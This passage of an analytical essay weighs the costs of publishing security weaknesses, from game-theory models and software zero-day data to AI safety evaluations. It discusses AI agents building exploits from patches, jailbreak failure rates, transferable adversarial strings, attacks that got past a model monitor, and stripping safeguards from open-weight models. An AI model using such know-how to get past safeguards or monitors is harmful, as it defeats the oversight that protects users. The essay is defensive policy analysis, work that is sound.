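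Powell also found that protection may matter more than secrecy when vulnerable sites are easier to improve. Suppose the weak route has a faulty lock, and a full-time guard would lower the attacker's success rate from 80% to 20% there, but only from 20% to 0% on the strong route. Putting the guard on the weak route leaves both routes at 20%, so the attacker learns where the flaw is but gains nothing from knowing. Splitting the guard's time equally would leave the routes at 50% and 10%, and an attacker choosing at random would succeed 30% of the time.

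Software updates raise the same problem, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw that was repaired, then attack customers who haven't installed the update. Suppose 1,000 firms use a program with a flaw that attackers have a 30% chance of discovering on their own this year. Without an update, an average of 300 firms would be exposed. If an update reveals the flaw and 60% of firms install it promptly, 400 are exposed. The developer could instead hide the repair among many routine changes. If that left attackers with a 50% chance of knowing about the flaw, an average of 200 firms would be exposed. Releasing updates on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything needs urgent repair, is a form of pooling.

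### When both sides are still searching

In the models so far, the defender knows where the weakness is. Often nobody does, and published information would help both sides look for it. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) ask when a government should release information that terrorists could use. They distinguish *general information*, which people can analyse to find unknown weaknesses, from *target-specific information*, which reveals a weakness the government already knows about.

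Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja used published data on the performance of fingerprint readers, which is general information, to show that terrorists could evade an American border check by presenting fingerprints of poor quality. They also found that asking people with poor prints for more fingers would counter this, even if the terrorists knew about it. The government was adopting a version of this remedy when Shapiro and Siegel wrote. The programme's managers had never considered that anyone might cheat the system this way, so they would not have known to consult an expert about it.

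In Shapiro and Siegel's model, the government and the terrorists search the same set of targets. An attack always succeeds unless the government has already found the target, in which case it always fails. The longer the terrorists search, the more likely they are to find a valuable target, but the more likely the government is to have found it too. At some point the terrorists stop searching and attack the best target they have seen. General information speeds up both searches.

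Suppose there are 100 targets. A successful attack would do £10 million of damage at each of ten targets and £1 million at each of the others. Searching takes time but no money, and the terrorists decide in advance how many months to spend on it. The table applies the model's formula to four pairs of search speeds.

| Information policy | Targets terrorists check each month | Targets government checks each month | When they attack | Average damage |
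|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 5 | 5 | After 4 months | £7.3 million |
| Release that helps both equally | 10 | 10 | After 2 months | £7.3 million |
| Release that helps the government more | 10 | 20 | After 1 month | £5.6 million |
| Release that helps the terrorists more | 20 | 10 | After 1 month | £8.2 million |

If publishing a weakness doubles the speed of both the government's search and the terrorists' search, the only effect is that the attack comes sooner. Publishing reduces the damage when it speeds up the government's search more than the terrorists'. Shapiro and Siegel think this is the usual case, because the government can draw on universities, companies and independent analysts, while small underground groups do little research. They accept that larger groups with safe havens, such as al-Qaeda in Afghanistan in the 1990s, can do more research.

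The model also assumes that the government repairs everything it finds. If the government in the example could repair only five targets a month, it would gain nothing from finding 20. The terrorists would still search twice as fast, and the average damage would rise to £8.3 million. An organisation with a long list of unrepaired flaws therefore has less reason to invite strangers to look for more.

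### Naming a particular target

Target-specific information leaves less to search for, so the question is again what the attacker already knows. In a simple version of Shapiro and Siegel's model, he attacks a target only if he knows about it. Let *k* be the probability that he knows already, *s* the chance that his attack succeeds if the government keeps quiet, and *s′* the chance that it succeeds after release. If release makes sure that he knows, it pays when

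*k* > *s′*/*s*

Suppose publishing a chemical plant's weakness would lead its owner to improve security and reduce an attacker's chance of success from 80% to 20%. The government should publish if there is more than a 25% chance that the attacker already knows about the weakness. Shapiro and Siegel suggest estimating this probability roughly from how easy the weakness is to see. Anyone could discover that trains carried dangerous chemicals within a few blocks of the US Capitol, so discussing those trains gave terrorists little new information. If the swabs used at airports missed a certain class of explosives, terrorists would need to do a lot of research to find out, so the government would do better to keep quiet.

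Publicity can also make owners act when a private warning wouldn't. The owner of a chemical plant would pay to rebuild it after an attack but probably wouldn't pay for all the harm to the neighbours. The owner therefore spends too little on protection. American power companies kept few spare transformers, although replacing a large one could take months. Shapiro and Siegel report that the industry began to take the problem seriously only after many articles described it.

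Officials may keep quiet even when publishing a weakness would make people safer, because they expect blame if an attack follows. Suppose this blame makes an attack 50% worse for the officials if they have published the plant's weakness than if they have kept quiet. They will then publish only if the attacker is more than 37.5% likely to know the weakness already, although publishing would make the public safer at any likelihood above 25%. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 American homeland security officials, and 53% thought a backlash very likely if they released information about a weakness and someone then attacked it.

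If publishing a plant's weakness makes that plant safer, the attacker may move to another plant that the government values more. It may then be better to leave the weakness unpublished, or to improve both plants together.

Release and protection can reinforce each other. Suppose there is a 60% chance that an attacker already knows about a plant, and releasing information about it would ensure that he knows. The table gives his chance of success if he attacks.

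| | Government keeps quiet | Government publishes |
|---|---|---|
| No extra guards | 80% | 70% |
| Extra guards | 60% | 30% |

Without extra guards, silence is better, because the attacker succeeds 48% of the time (60% of 80%), compared with 70% after publication. With extra guards, publication is better, because he succeeds 30% of the time, compared with 36% under silence. The guards also help more after publication, because outside experts have shown them what to watch for. Information about disease genomes may work similarly. It could help terrorists, but it also helps companies develop vaccines faster, which frees money the government would have spent on stockpiling medicines.

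Shapiro and Siegel conclude that a government with more to spend on protection should release more information. In their survey, 97% of officials said that resources for counter-terrorism had grown since 2000, but 67% said that secrecy had grown too. They see this as evidence that officials were not weighing the question properly, or were putting the fear of blame first. But the survey covers only graduates of one training centre, and the conclusion depends on an assumption in the *Mathematical Appendix for Is This Paper Dangerous?* that information makes each unit of protection more effective. A thick wall may work just as well whether or not anyone has published the weakness behind it, and in that case having more money for walls would not be a reason to publish.

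### Showing strength and hiding weakness

Bier modeled a defender who doesn't know what the attacker values, and concluded that such a defender should prefer her allocation to be public. Making it public lets the defender commit first, which can steer the attacker towards less damaging targets or deter him altogether.

This seems to contradict Powell's advice to hide weak sites because the two models differ in what the attacker knows. In Bier's model, the attacker can see how vulnerable each asset is, and the defender has divided her resources as well as she can, so she mostly shows him strength. Bier adds that a defender who has spent badly and left valuable assets open might prefer to keep that secret. In Powell's model, the attacker sees the spending but has to guess the vulnerability, so the spending can reveal it.

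A street of houses shows both effects. Suppose every house contains £1,000 and half the houses have alarms. A burglar succeeds 20% of the time at a house with an alarm and 80% at one without. The cost of an attempt varies from burglar to burglar, spread evenly between £0 and £1,000, and a burglar tries only if he expects to take more than his attempt would cost. The table gives the owner's average loss for each burglar who considers the house.

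| | Burglar can't tell | Burglar can tell |
|---|---|---|
| House with an alarm | £100 | £40 |
| House without an alarm | £400 | £640 |

Owners should advertise an alarm if they have one and keep quiet if they don't. But keeping quiet protects owners without alarms only while some owners with alarms also keep quiet. If everyone with an alarm puts up a sign, burglars will realise that a house without a sign has no alarm, and the average loss for such a house rises to £640.

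A landlord who owned the whole street would lose an average of £250 per house if he hid which houses had alarms, compared with £340 if burglars could tell. This is one of the exceptions that Bier allows. Her model assumes that the defender can divide protection as finely as she likes, and that the first pound spent on an asset does the most good. If the landlord could put half an alarm in every house, and that cut the burglar's chance of success to 40%, he could announce it and lose only £160 per house. But alarms and air marshals can't be divided, so Bier accepts that the authorities should keep secret which flights have a marshal.

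A defender can hide where a defence is and still make its existence public. Boyd cites research on Lojack, a concealed transmitter that lets the police trace stolen cars. Visible steering locks send thieves to the next car, but Lojack reduced car theft more widely because thieves knew that some cars had it and couldn't tell which. Suppose a thief earns £400 from each car he steals but pays a £5,000 fine if caught, and one car in ten has a transmitter that always leads to his arrest. If he can see which cars have it, he steals one without it and earns £400. If he can't, he loses £100 per theft on average, so he has no reason to steal any.

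### Bluffs and partial truths

A defender can also mislead the attacker about her defences. In *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation* (2011), Zhuang and Bier modelled a defender who moves first and chooses whether to disclose true, false or no information about her resource allocation. Their 2010 paper, *Reasons for Secrecy and Deception in Homeland-Security Resource Allocation*, collects the reasons that earlier models gave for hiding or misrepresenting a defence.

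Deception can work even against an attacker who knows that the defender bluffs. In the building where a guard takes 20 points off either route, the owner could put him at the weak route two days in three and at the strong route one day in three. An attacker who always goes where he sees the guard reaches the weak route two times in three, and he succeeds 60% of the time there but never at the strong route, so he averages 40%. An attacker who avoids the guard reaches the strong route two times in three and the weak one otherwise, and he also averages 40%. The attacker can't do better even though he knows the odds, so the occasional bluff protects the building as well as dividing the guard's time equally would.

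Freeman, Conitzer and colleagues note that a defender can gain by committing to a rule for sending random signals about her actions. Suppose a guard protects a shop on 40% of days. A thief gains £1,000 if the guard is absent and loses £1,000 if he is present, so an attempt is worth £200 on average and the thief tries every day. The owner then starts hanging a "guard on duty" sign on every day the guard is there and on two thirds of the days he isn't. The sign is true half the time, so a thief who sees it expects to gain nothing, and making the false signs slightly rarer would deter him. He would then try only on the days without a sign, and would succeed on about 20% of all days instead of 60%. He would still succeed on 60% of days if the owner hung the sign only when the guard was there, or if it hung there every day and so gave him no information.

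Bluffing can also hide what the defender values. Some attackers want to destroy whatever matters most to her, and they infer it from what she protects. Bier suggests that she might keep her spending secret or protect things she doesn't care about. Advertising strength can backfire with attackers who want the prestige of beating a strong defence, such as hackers who take pride in breaking into the US Department of Defense.

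The shop's sign works only if the thief can't look through the window and the owner keeps to the stated proportions even when nobody is checking. If she used the sign every day, the thief would eventually notice and ignore it. A false claim about a safeguard also misleads honest customers, who may take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

### The case for restraint

Boyd argues that people publish too many weaknesses, and that scientists, journalists and officials should restrain themselves voluntarily. For a security weakness, his main test is whether anybody can repair it in time. If nobody can, publishing it does little except help the attacker. He also asks whether the finder could have alerted the government in some other way.

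His examples include reports by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. In 2003 the GAO described weaknesses in the licensing of radioactive materials. Four years later, its investigators set up a sham company with only a post office box, obtained a licence, and altered it so that they could buy as much material as they liked. The regulator suspended its licensing programme only after this second investigation, so anyone who read the first report could have learned of a weakness that stayed open for years.

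Shapiro and Siegel give contrary examples, such as GAO reports that helped overcome the nuclear industry's resistance to stricter security. The cases in both papers were chosen to illustrate an argument, so they don't show how often publication leads to a repair.

Shapiro and Siegel disagree most directly with Boyd over a 2005 analysis by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of how a terrorist could poison many people through the American dairy supply. An official at the Department of Health and Human Services had asked the journal not to publish it. Shapiro and Siegel note that Wein and Liu had briefed the government and the industry months earlier and had identified fairly easy remedies. They think the department's objection made sense only if it knew that the industry had not acted. Boyd objects to the journal's defence that anyone could find the useful facts through a simple internet search. He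 argues that thinking of an attack is part of the work, and that harmless facts can become dangerous when combined. In a government experiment in 1964, three young physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons produced a workable bomb design from published literature.

Both arguments could be right. Boyd argues that terrorists probably didn't know about the weakness, and Shapiro and Siegel argue that publication could make the industry repair it. If the two-route example applied, with a 10% chance that attackers already knew and a 20% chance of repair without publication, publishing would be better than silence if it raised the chance of repair above 56%. Whether to publish would then depend on how the dairy industry was likely to respond.

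Boyd has some evidence that attackers don't think of everything themselves. In a 1999 memo, the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. But Boyd concedes that people had identified weaknesses in countless targets since 2001 without terrorists exploiting them. He thinks this record is a poor guide to the future because one spectacular attack could overturn it. Terrorists may have made little use of what they read, or few of them may have been in a position to attack.

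He opposes formal censorship, partly because trying to suppress information can show that it is valuable. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. Hugh DeWitt, a government physicist, thought the article would have attracted little attention if officials had declined to comment. In 2010 the Pentagon bought and destroyed 9,500 copies of a former intelligence officer's memoir, but dozens of advance copies were already in circulation. Readers could compare them with the censored second printing and see which passages the Pentagon wanted to hide.

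## What disclosure has done in practice, in software and in AI safety evaluations

Software provides the best evidence of how many attackers already know about a weakness and how likely it is to be repaired, because people have published software flaws for decades and security companies keep records of attacks.

### Attacks before and after a flaw becomes public

A *zero-day attack* uses a flaw that nobody has yet made public. Such attacks are hard to count as they happen because nobody knows what to look for, so Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, counted them in retrospect. They worked at Symantec, an antivirus company that had records of the programs downloaded on 11 million computers. They searched these records for malicious files that exploited flaws which had since become public. A file that had reached someone's computer before its flaw was public was evidence of a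 zero-day attack.

"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of data from 11 million computers, identified 18 flaws from 2008 to 2011 that attackers had exploited before public disclosure, in what are called zero-day attacks. Nobody had previously linked 11 of these flaws to such attacks. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a range of 19 days to 30 months. For 15 of the 18 flaws, they reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers.

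After disclosure, attacks increased by a factor of 2 to 100,000. Part of this increase may come from how Bilge and Dumitras measured it. They counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, and they missed early attacks that used documents or altered the file for each victim. Their search also missed 24 zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts had already reported. But these gaps are unlikely to explain an increase of several thousand times.

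In the two-route building, the attacker either knew the weak route or didn't. Here, a few groups knew about the 18 flaws and a great many others did not, so secrecy protected most people from most attackers, while the few who knew had months to attack almost undisturbed.

Suppose a group uses a secret flaw to break into ten computers a month. Disclosing the flaw stops the group, but other criminals then break into 1,000 computers a month for two months, until most users have updated. If every break-in did the same harm, disclosure would take almost 17 years to prevent as much harm as those 2,000 break-ins caused. But if the group picks its targets carefully and does 200 times as much harm each time, disclosure would take only a month. Judging whether disclosure does more good than harm therefore requires some estimate of the harm each attack does, as well as a count of attacks.

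Attackers also change their behaviour when they expect disclosure. In 2011, the people who broke into the security company RSA sent the same malicious file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw it exploited became public, apparently to use the flaw while they could. Some buyers of secret flaws pay in instalments that stop once a patch appears, so the prospect of early disclosure lowers the price a seller can get.

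### The figures for 2025 and 2026

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 flaws that attackers used in 2025 before a patch was public, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. In one case, criminals were breaking into Oracle's business software by 9 August 2025, weeks before Oracle had a patch.

The yearly count has been fairly stable, but the average time from a patch to the first known attack has fallen sharply. Google put it at 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that the first known attack came before the patch, on average. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on investigations by Google's incident response business, Mandiant, estimates −7 days for 2025.

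An average can be negative even when most attacks come after the patch. If criminals exploit three flaws 20 days after their patches and a fourth 88 days before its patch, the average is also −7 days. The full distribution is more informative, and the security company VulnCheck publishes one. VulnCheck measures from the day a flaw gets its entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. The table uses counts from its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) and covers 884 flaws with first evidence of attack in 2025 and 495 in the first half of 2026.

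| First known attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| 1 to 2 years after | 10.4% | 11.3% |
| 2 to 4 years after | 13.2% | 7.5% |
| More than 4 years after | 12.6% | 11.1% |

The share of flaws attacked on or before publication was 23.6% in 2024, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), so 2025 looks more like a high year than part of a steady rise. The median time from publication to attack fell from 120 days to 80, which Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, takes as a sign that attacks are coming faster. But the share of flaws attacked within 31 days barely changed, from 38.0% to 38.6%. Almost all of the fall in the median comes from changes after the first month, including fewer first attacks on flaws more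 than two years old.

Some of the flaws in the first row weren't secret when the attacks began. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026) that developers sometimes issue a public warning first, and the flaw is added to the catalogue after an attack. VulnCheck also sells information about exploited flaws, but its figures here are less alarming than Google's.

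Patches protect only those who install them, and organisations have become slower to do so. SecurityWeek (2026) reports from Verizon's yearly study of data breaches that the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43 in 2025. Organisations fully patched only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier. The median organisation also had 50% more of these flaws to patch. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*, 31% of breaches in the same study began with an exploited flaw, up from 20%.

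### From a patch to an attack

A patch shows an attacker which part of a program the developer changed, but working out how to exploit the old version used to take an expert days or weeks. The WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it. Several groups have now measured how much of the work of developing exploits from patches AI can do.

Pu, Li and colleagues (*Patch-to-PoC*, 2026) gave an AI agent the patches for 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on Android phones and most cloud servers. The agent could read the code, run the unpatched version and watch it fail. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, 2025) used a team of AI agents on 841 flaws in many kinds of software. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, 2026) tested models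 made by their employer, Anthropic, on patches for Firefox and Windows. The last two rows of the table give their results for the strongest of those models, Claude Mythos Preview.

| Software | What the AI had | Result | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Patch and source code | Triggered 56 of 100 flaws | 19 minutes and $4 per flaw |
| Many programs | Catalogue entry, source code, and any patch or advisory | Exploited 428 of 841 flaws | $2.77 per flaw |
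| Firefox's JavaScript engine | Patch and two test versions | Exploited 8 of 18 flaws | About 12 hours for all 8 |
| Windows kernel | Old and new programs, without source code | Took full control with 8 of 21 flaws | $15,700 in total |

The results aren't equally serious, because Pu and colleagues counted a crash as a success, and an attacker must do much more to control a machine than to crash it. The flaws they used all came from a contest in which people had already shown how to exploit them. Some of the advisories that Ullah and colleagues used already described an attack. Even so, the reduction in labour is large. In an earlier project that Ullah and colleagues cite, experts spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux flaws, or nearly ten hours each.

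Xiao and colleagues set a stricter test by requiring each exploit to work on the old version and fail on the new one. But they attacked only Firefox's engine, not the whole browser, and they note that a real attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Their results don't fully support their claim that one person could turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars, because most of the patches they tried never became full exploits. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days* describes a similar result for Linux, where the same model picked 40 promising flaws out of 100 and built working exploits for more than half of those 40.

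Fast exploits matter most when a repair becomes visible before people can install it. The Firefox patches appeared in public source code a median of 19 days before the release of a version that contained them. Mythos Preview built its first exploit in under an hour. Linux users can wait longer, because each company that distributes its own version has to add the repair to it. Pu and colleagues note that this often takes dozens of days and sometimes more than half a year.

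Suppose half the computers that need an update get it within 43 days, half of the rest in the next 43 days, and so on. If criminals take 30 days to build an attack, the average computer is exposed for 38 days. If they take one day, it's exposed for 61 days. To bring the average back to 38 days, half the remaining computers would have to update every 27 days. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, now releases its smaller updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies in June to fix the most dangerous flaws first and let others wait. According to Garrity, the shortest deadline is three days.

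By the middle of 2026, the change had not clearly reached real attacks. Kutscher writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Garrity found that in the first half of 2026, attackers targeted about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025, even though many more flaws were being published. He also traced 1,061 flaws that AI had helped find. Attackers had used 14 of them, about the same proportion as for other flaws. But evidence of an attack often surfaces months later, and few attackers had access to the strongest models.

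### Whether deadlines speed repair

Many people who find a flaw tell only the developer and set a date when they will publish it. The deadline gives the developer a reason to fix the flaw quickly, while most attackers still don't know about it.

Bilge and Dumitras note that developers give priority to flaws that are public or about to become public, but the studies they review disagree about how much disclosure helps. Arora and colleagues and Cavusoglu and colleagues both used ideas from game theory and came to opposite conclusions about whether patches would follow disclosure immediately. Ozment and colleagues concluded that disclosure improves security, while Rescorla and colleagues, with less data, could not find equally strong evidence. Bilge and Dumitras attribute the disagreement to a lack of field data, including data on how quickly people patch their computers after a disclosure.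 They can show that attacks rise after disclosure, but not whether faster repair offsets the increase.

A deadline also has to be believable. Suppose a rushed repair costs a developer £50,000, and publication of an unrepaired flaw would cost it £200,000 in lost sales. The developer will hurry only if it thinks the chance of publication is above 25%. A finder who lets deadlines pass without publishing makes her next deadline less effective, even if she had a good reason each time.

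In 2026 Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search other people's software and, according to Garrity, announced 23,019 findings and opened a public ledger with 1,611 entries. He found that more than 150 findings had passed the deadline in Anthropic's disclosure policy without any update to the ledger. Publishing them on time might have exposed users of software that developers had not finished fixing, but when Anthropic stays silent past the deadline, those developers learn that they can take longer.

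### What an AI evaluation can give away

A published safety evaluation of an AI model can reveal the model's weak points, as a list of software flaws does, but how much it reveals varies widely. In the earlier example with 100 types of harmful request, the safeguard failed 5% of the time for one type and almost never for the others.

| What the company publishes | Tries an attacker needs on average | What an outsider can do with it |
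|---|---|---|
| The overall failure rate | About 1,670 | Compare it with the rate for an earlier version |
| The weak type of request | 20 | Test that type and propose a repair |
| A wording that always works | 1 | Reproduce the failure and check the repair |

Detailed test results help an attacker only if they cover something he wants. Franco's tests of Fable 5.1 found a failure rate of 7.63% overall and 45.6% for psychological manipulation. An attacker who wants any failure can use this to cut his average number of tries from 13 to about two, but the second figure is no use to someone who wants help breaking into computers. A company can therefore publish results for subjects where one success does little harm and be more careful about publishing them where one success could be catastrophic.

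Figures on the effort an attack takes can help an attacker decide whether to start. In the experiment with 127 remote workers, attacks on GPT-5-Mini with extra training and a monitor succeeded on 7.1% of tasks, after an average of 43 attempts per task. An attacker who can make only ten attempts may choose another target, so a company with strong safeguards has a reason to publish such figures.

Tests of what a model can do also affect the attacker's decision. Xiao and colleagues switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models and found that the models could then turn some patches into exploits. The result gives criminals a reason to try to get past those safeguards. It also gives every software company a reason to shorten the wait for updates, even if the company hasn't seen an exploit.

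Publishing a list of untested areas helps attackers, but less than it may seem. The earlier red team, with 1,000 tries, covered 37 of 100 areas and found about two of the ten weak ones. If the company repairs those two, 10% of the untested areas are still weak, compared with about 4% of the tested ones and 8% overall. An attacker who uses the list to target untested areas will therefore find weak ones about a quarter more often than one who picks at random. A second red team gets the same benefit. As with other general information, the list does more good than harm if friendly testers search harder than attackers and the company repairs what they find.

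### How much testers publish

In recent work on patches, Xiao and colleagues published success rates, times, costs and a description of their test equipment, but no working exploits. They used only Firefox flaws whose fixes had been public for at least 90 days, and their post, published in June, used Windows flaws from January and February. Readers learn what the model can do and roughly what it costs, but they still have to build the exploits themselves.

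Ullah and colleagues published nearly everything, including the program, its code, the reproduced flaws and complete logs of the agents' work. Pu and colleagues plan to release their program too. The old exploits probably do limited harm, because the flaws had been public for months and many users had updated. But anyone can run the program on future flaws. Defenders can use it to identify vulnerable systems and urgent patches, while criminals can use it to build attacks. Whether the release helps depends on whether defenders or criminals use it more, and on whether defenders can patch flaws as fast as the program can exploit them.

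Anthropic also gave some defenders a head start. Willison, a software developer, quotes its announcement that partners in Project Glasswing would get Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in widely used systems. In Shapiro and Siegel's terms, this speeds up the defenders' search without speeding up the attackers'. The benefit is temporary if others build equally strong models, and it depends on defenders fixing flaws as fast as they are found. Garrity traced only 126 published catalogue entries to Anthropic's 23,019 findings. The remaining findings may be awaiting repair, or may be duplicates or false alarms.

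### Three differences from software

A software developer can often eliminate a flaw by correcting the faulty code. AI developers can add a filter or retrain the model, but this usually makes a failure rarer without ruling it out. For example, Self-RedTeam's training only about halved the largest model's failure rate on one set of disguised requests.

Partial repair makes disclosure harder to justify. In the two-route building, publishing the weakness was better than silence if the chance of a repair was more than 50%, assuming the repair cut the weak route's success rate from 80% to 20%. If the repair cut the rate only to 40%, the chance of a repair would have to be more than 75%. If it cut the rate only to 50%, publishing could never be better than silence. But if there were a 90% chance that the attacker already knew the weak route, publishing would be better even with a repair that cut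 the rate only to 40%, as long as the chance of that repair was more than 7.5%. So if a jailbreak is already circulating online, even an imperfect repair is usually reason enough to discuss it openly.

An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user at once, which is an advantage over most software developers. The company doesn't have to wait 43 days for customers to install an update, although it may need weeks to train a new version.

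The second difference is that one flaw may affect many companies' language models, because their developers trained them by similar methods on similar text. When ordinary programs share a flaw, it is usually because they share code, so developers can work out which ones to repair. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used open models to develop strings of text that also got past the safeguards of other companies' closed models, although the strings worked much better on some models than on others.

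Suppose five companies' models share a flaw and an attacker needs only one model that still has it. With the figures from the two-route building, publishing the flaw helps only if there is more than a 50% chance that all five companies repair it. If they act independently, each must have at least an 87% chance of doing so. A finder who warns only one company and then publishes may protect that company's customers but expose everyone else's, because the attacker will use whichever model still has the flaw.

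The third difference concerns *open-weight models*, whose developers publish the weights, the trained numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can keep a copy, so the developer can't repair or recall the ones already in circulation. Publishing a jailbreak therefore can't make those copies safer, but it may also do little harm, because people who have the weights can search for jailbreaks without limits or bans, or retrain the model to remove its safeguards. If there is a 90% chance that the attacker already knows the weakness, publishing it raises his chance of success only from 77% to 80%. A warning that cut the damage from each success by 4% would offset that increase. Some devices are in much the same position. Xiao and colleagues point to medical devices and industrial control systems that owners can rarely update.

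### Arrangements for telling the right people

Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed a system for reporting flaws in AI, modelled partly on the one used for software. Outside researchers would report flaws in a standard form, companies would promise not to punish people who test in good faith, and a central body would pass each report to everyone it might concern. If several companies shared a flaw, they could all begin repairs before the details became public.

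Legal protection matters because honest testing can look like an attack. If each failed attempt has a 5% chance of leading to a ban, a researcher who makes 50 has a 92% chance of losing her account. A criminal can plan for bans and buy another account, but a university researcher may give up, especially if the company might also sue. Exempting registered researchers would keep the bans in place for everyone else, although a criminal might try to register too.

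A private bounty pays the finder of a flaw to tell only the company. Software companies offering bounties have to compete with other buyers. Bilge and Dumitras describe programmes that paid up to $10,000 for a flaw and prizes of up to $60,000 for attacks on difficult targets such as Google's browser, at a time when a secret flaw could sell for as much as $250,000. A bounty doesn't have to match the highest price, because many people would rather not sell to criminals or spies. But if the contract forbids the finder from ever publishing, the company can pay her and leave the flaw in place. A deadline for publication would keep the company under pressure to fix it.

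Companies can also warn each other directly, but they don't always have a reason to, since an attacker who moves to a rival's model no longer threatens them. A company that finds a shared flaw first may even gain customers if its rivals suffer. The same conflict of interest led the two terminal owners to overspend on protection. A central body or a legal duty to share could reduce it.

Some governments require AI companies to publish safety information but let them remove sensitive parts. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2025, lets developers remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose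 AI agree to give regulators a full report, and to publish a summary when the public needs one to assess or reduce serious risks.

Redactions can reveal a weakness. If a company publishes its results for nine subjects and removes the tenth, readers may guess that the tenth went badly. The company can prevent this by choosing in advance which subjects to withhold and removing them from every report. This is Powell's pooling, and it works only if the company withholds those subjects even when the results are good.

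### What secrecy costs

When a company keeps its tests secret, outsiders can't tell whether a low attack success rate reflects a strong safeguard or a weak test. Most developers of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues studied had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues could show that these rates were wrong because they were able to attack the same defences themselves. If a company published only a success rate and let nobody else test the product, the same error could last for years.

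Secrecy also makes it harder to see whether repairs are happening. Garrity could count Anthropic's missed deadlines only because the company had published its policy and its ledger, and nobody could make the same count for a company that sets no public deadlines. His count doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to wait, but it gives outsiders a reason to ask why it did.

Finally, people who might help need enough detail to work with. Ullah and colleagues cite research finding that missing details in catalogue entries lowered the chance of reproducing a flaw by up to 44%. Missing details hinder criminals as well, but a criminal needs only one flaw that he can reproduce, while a hospital that wants to know which of its machines are vulnerable has to check them all.
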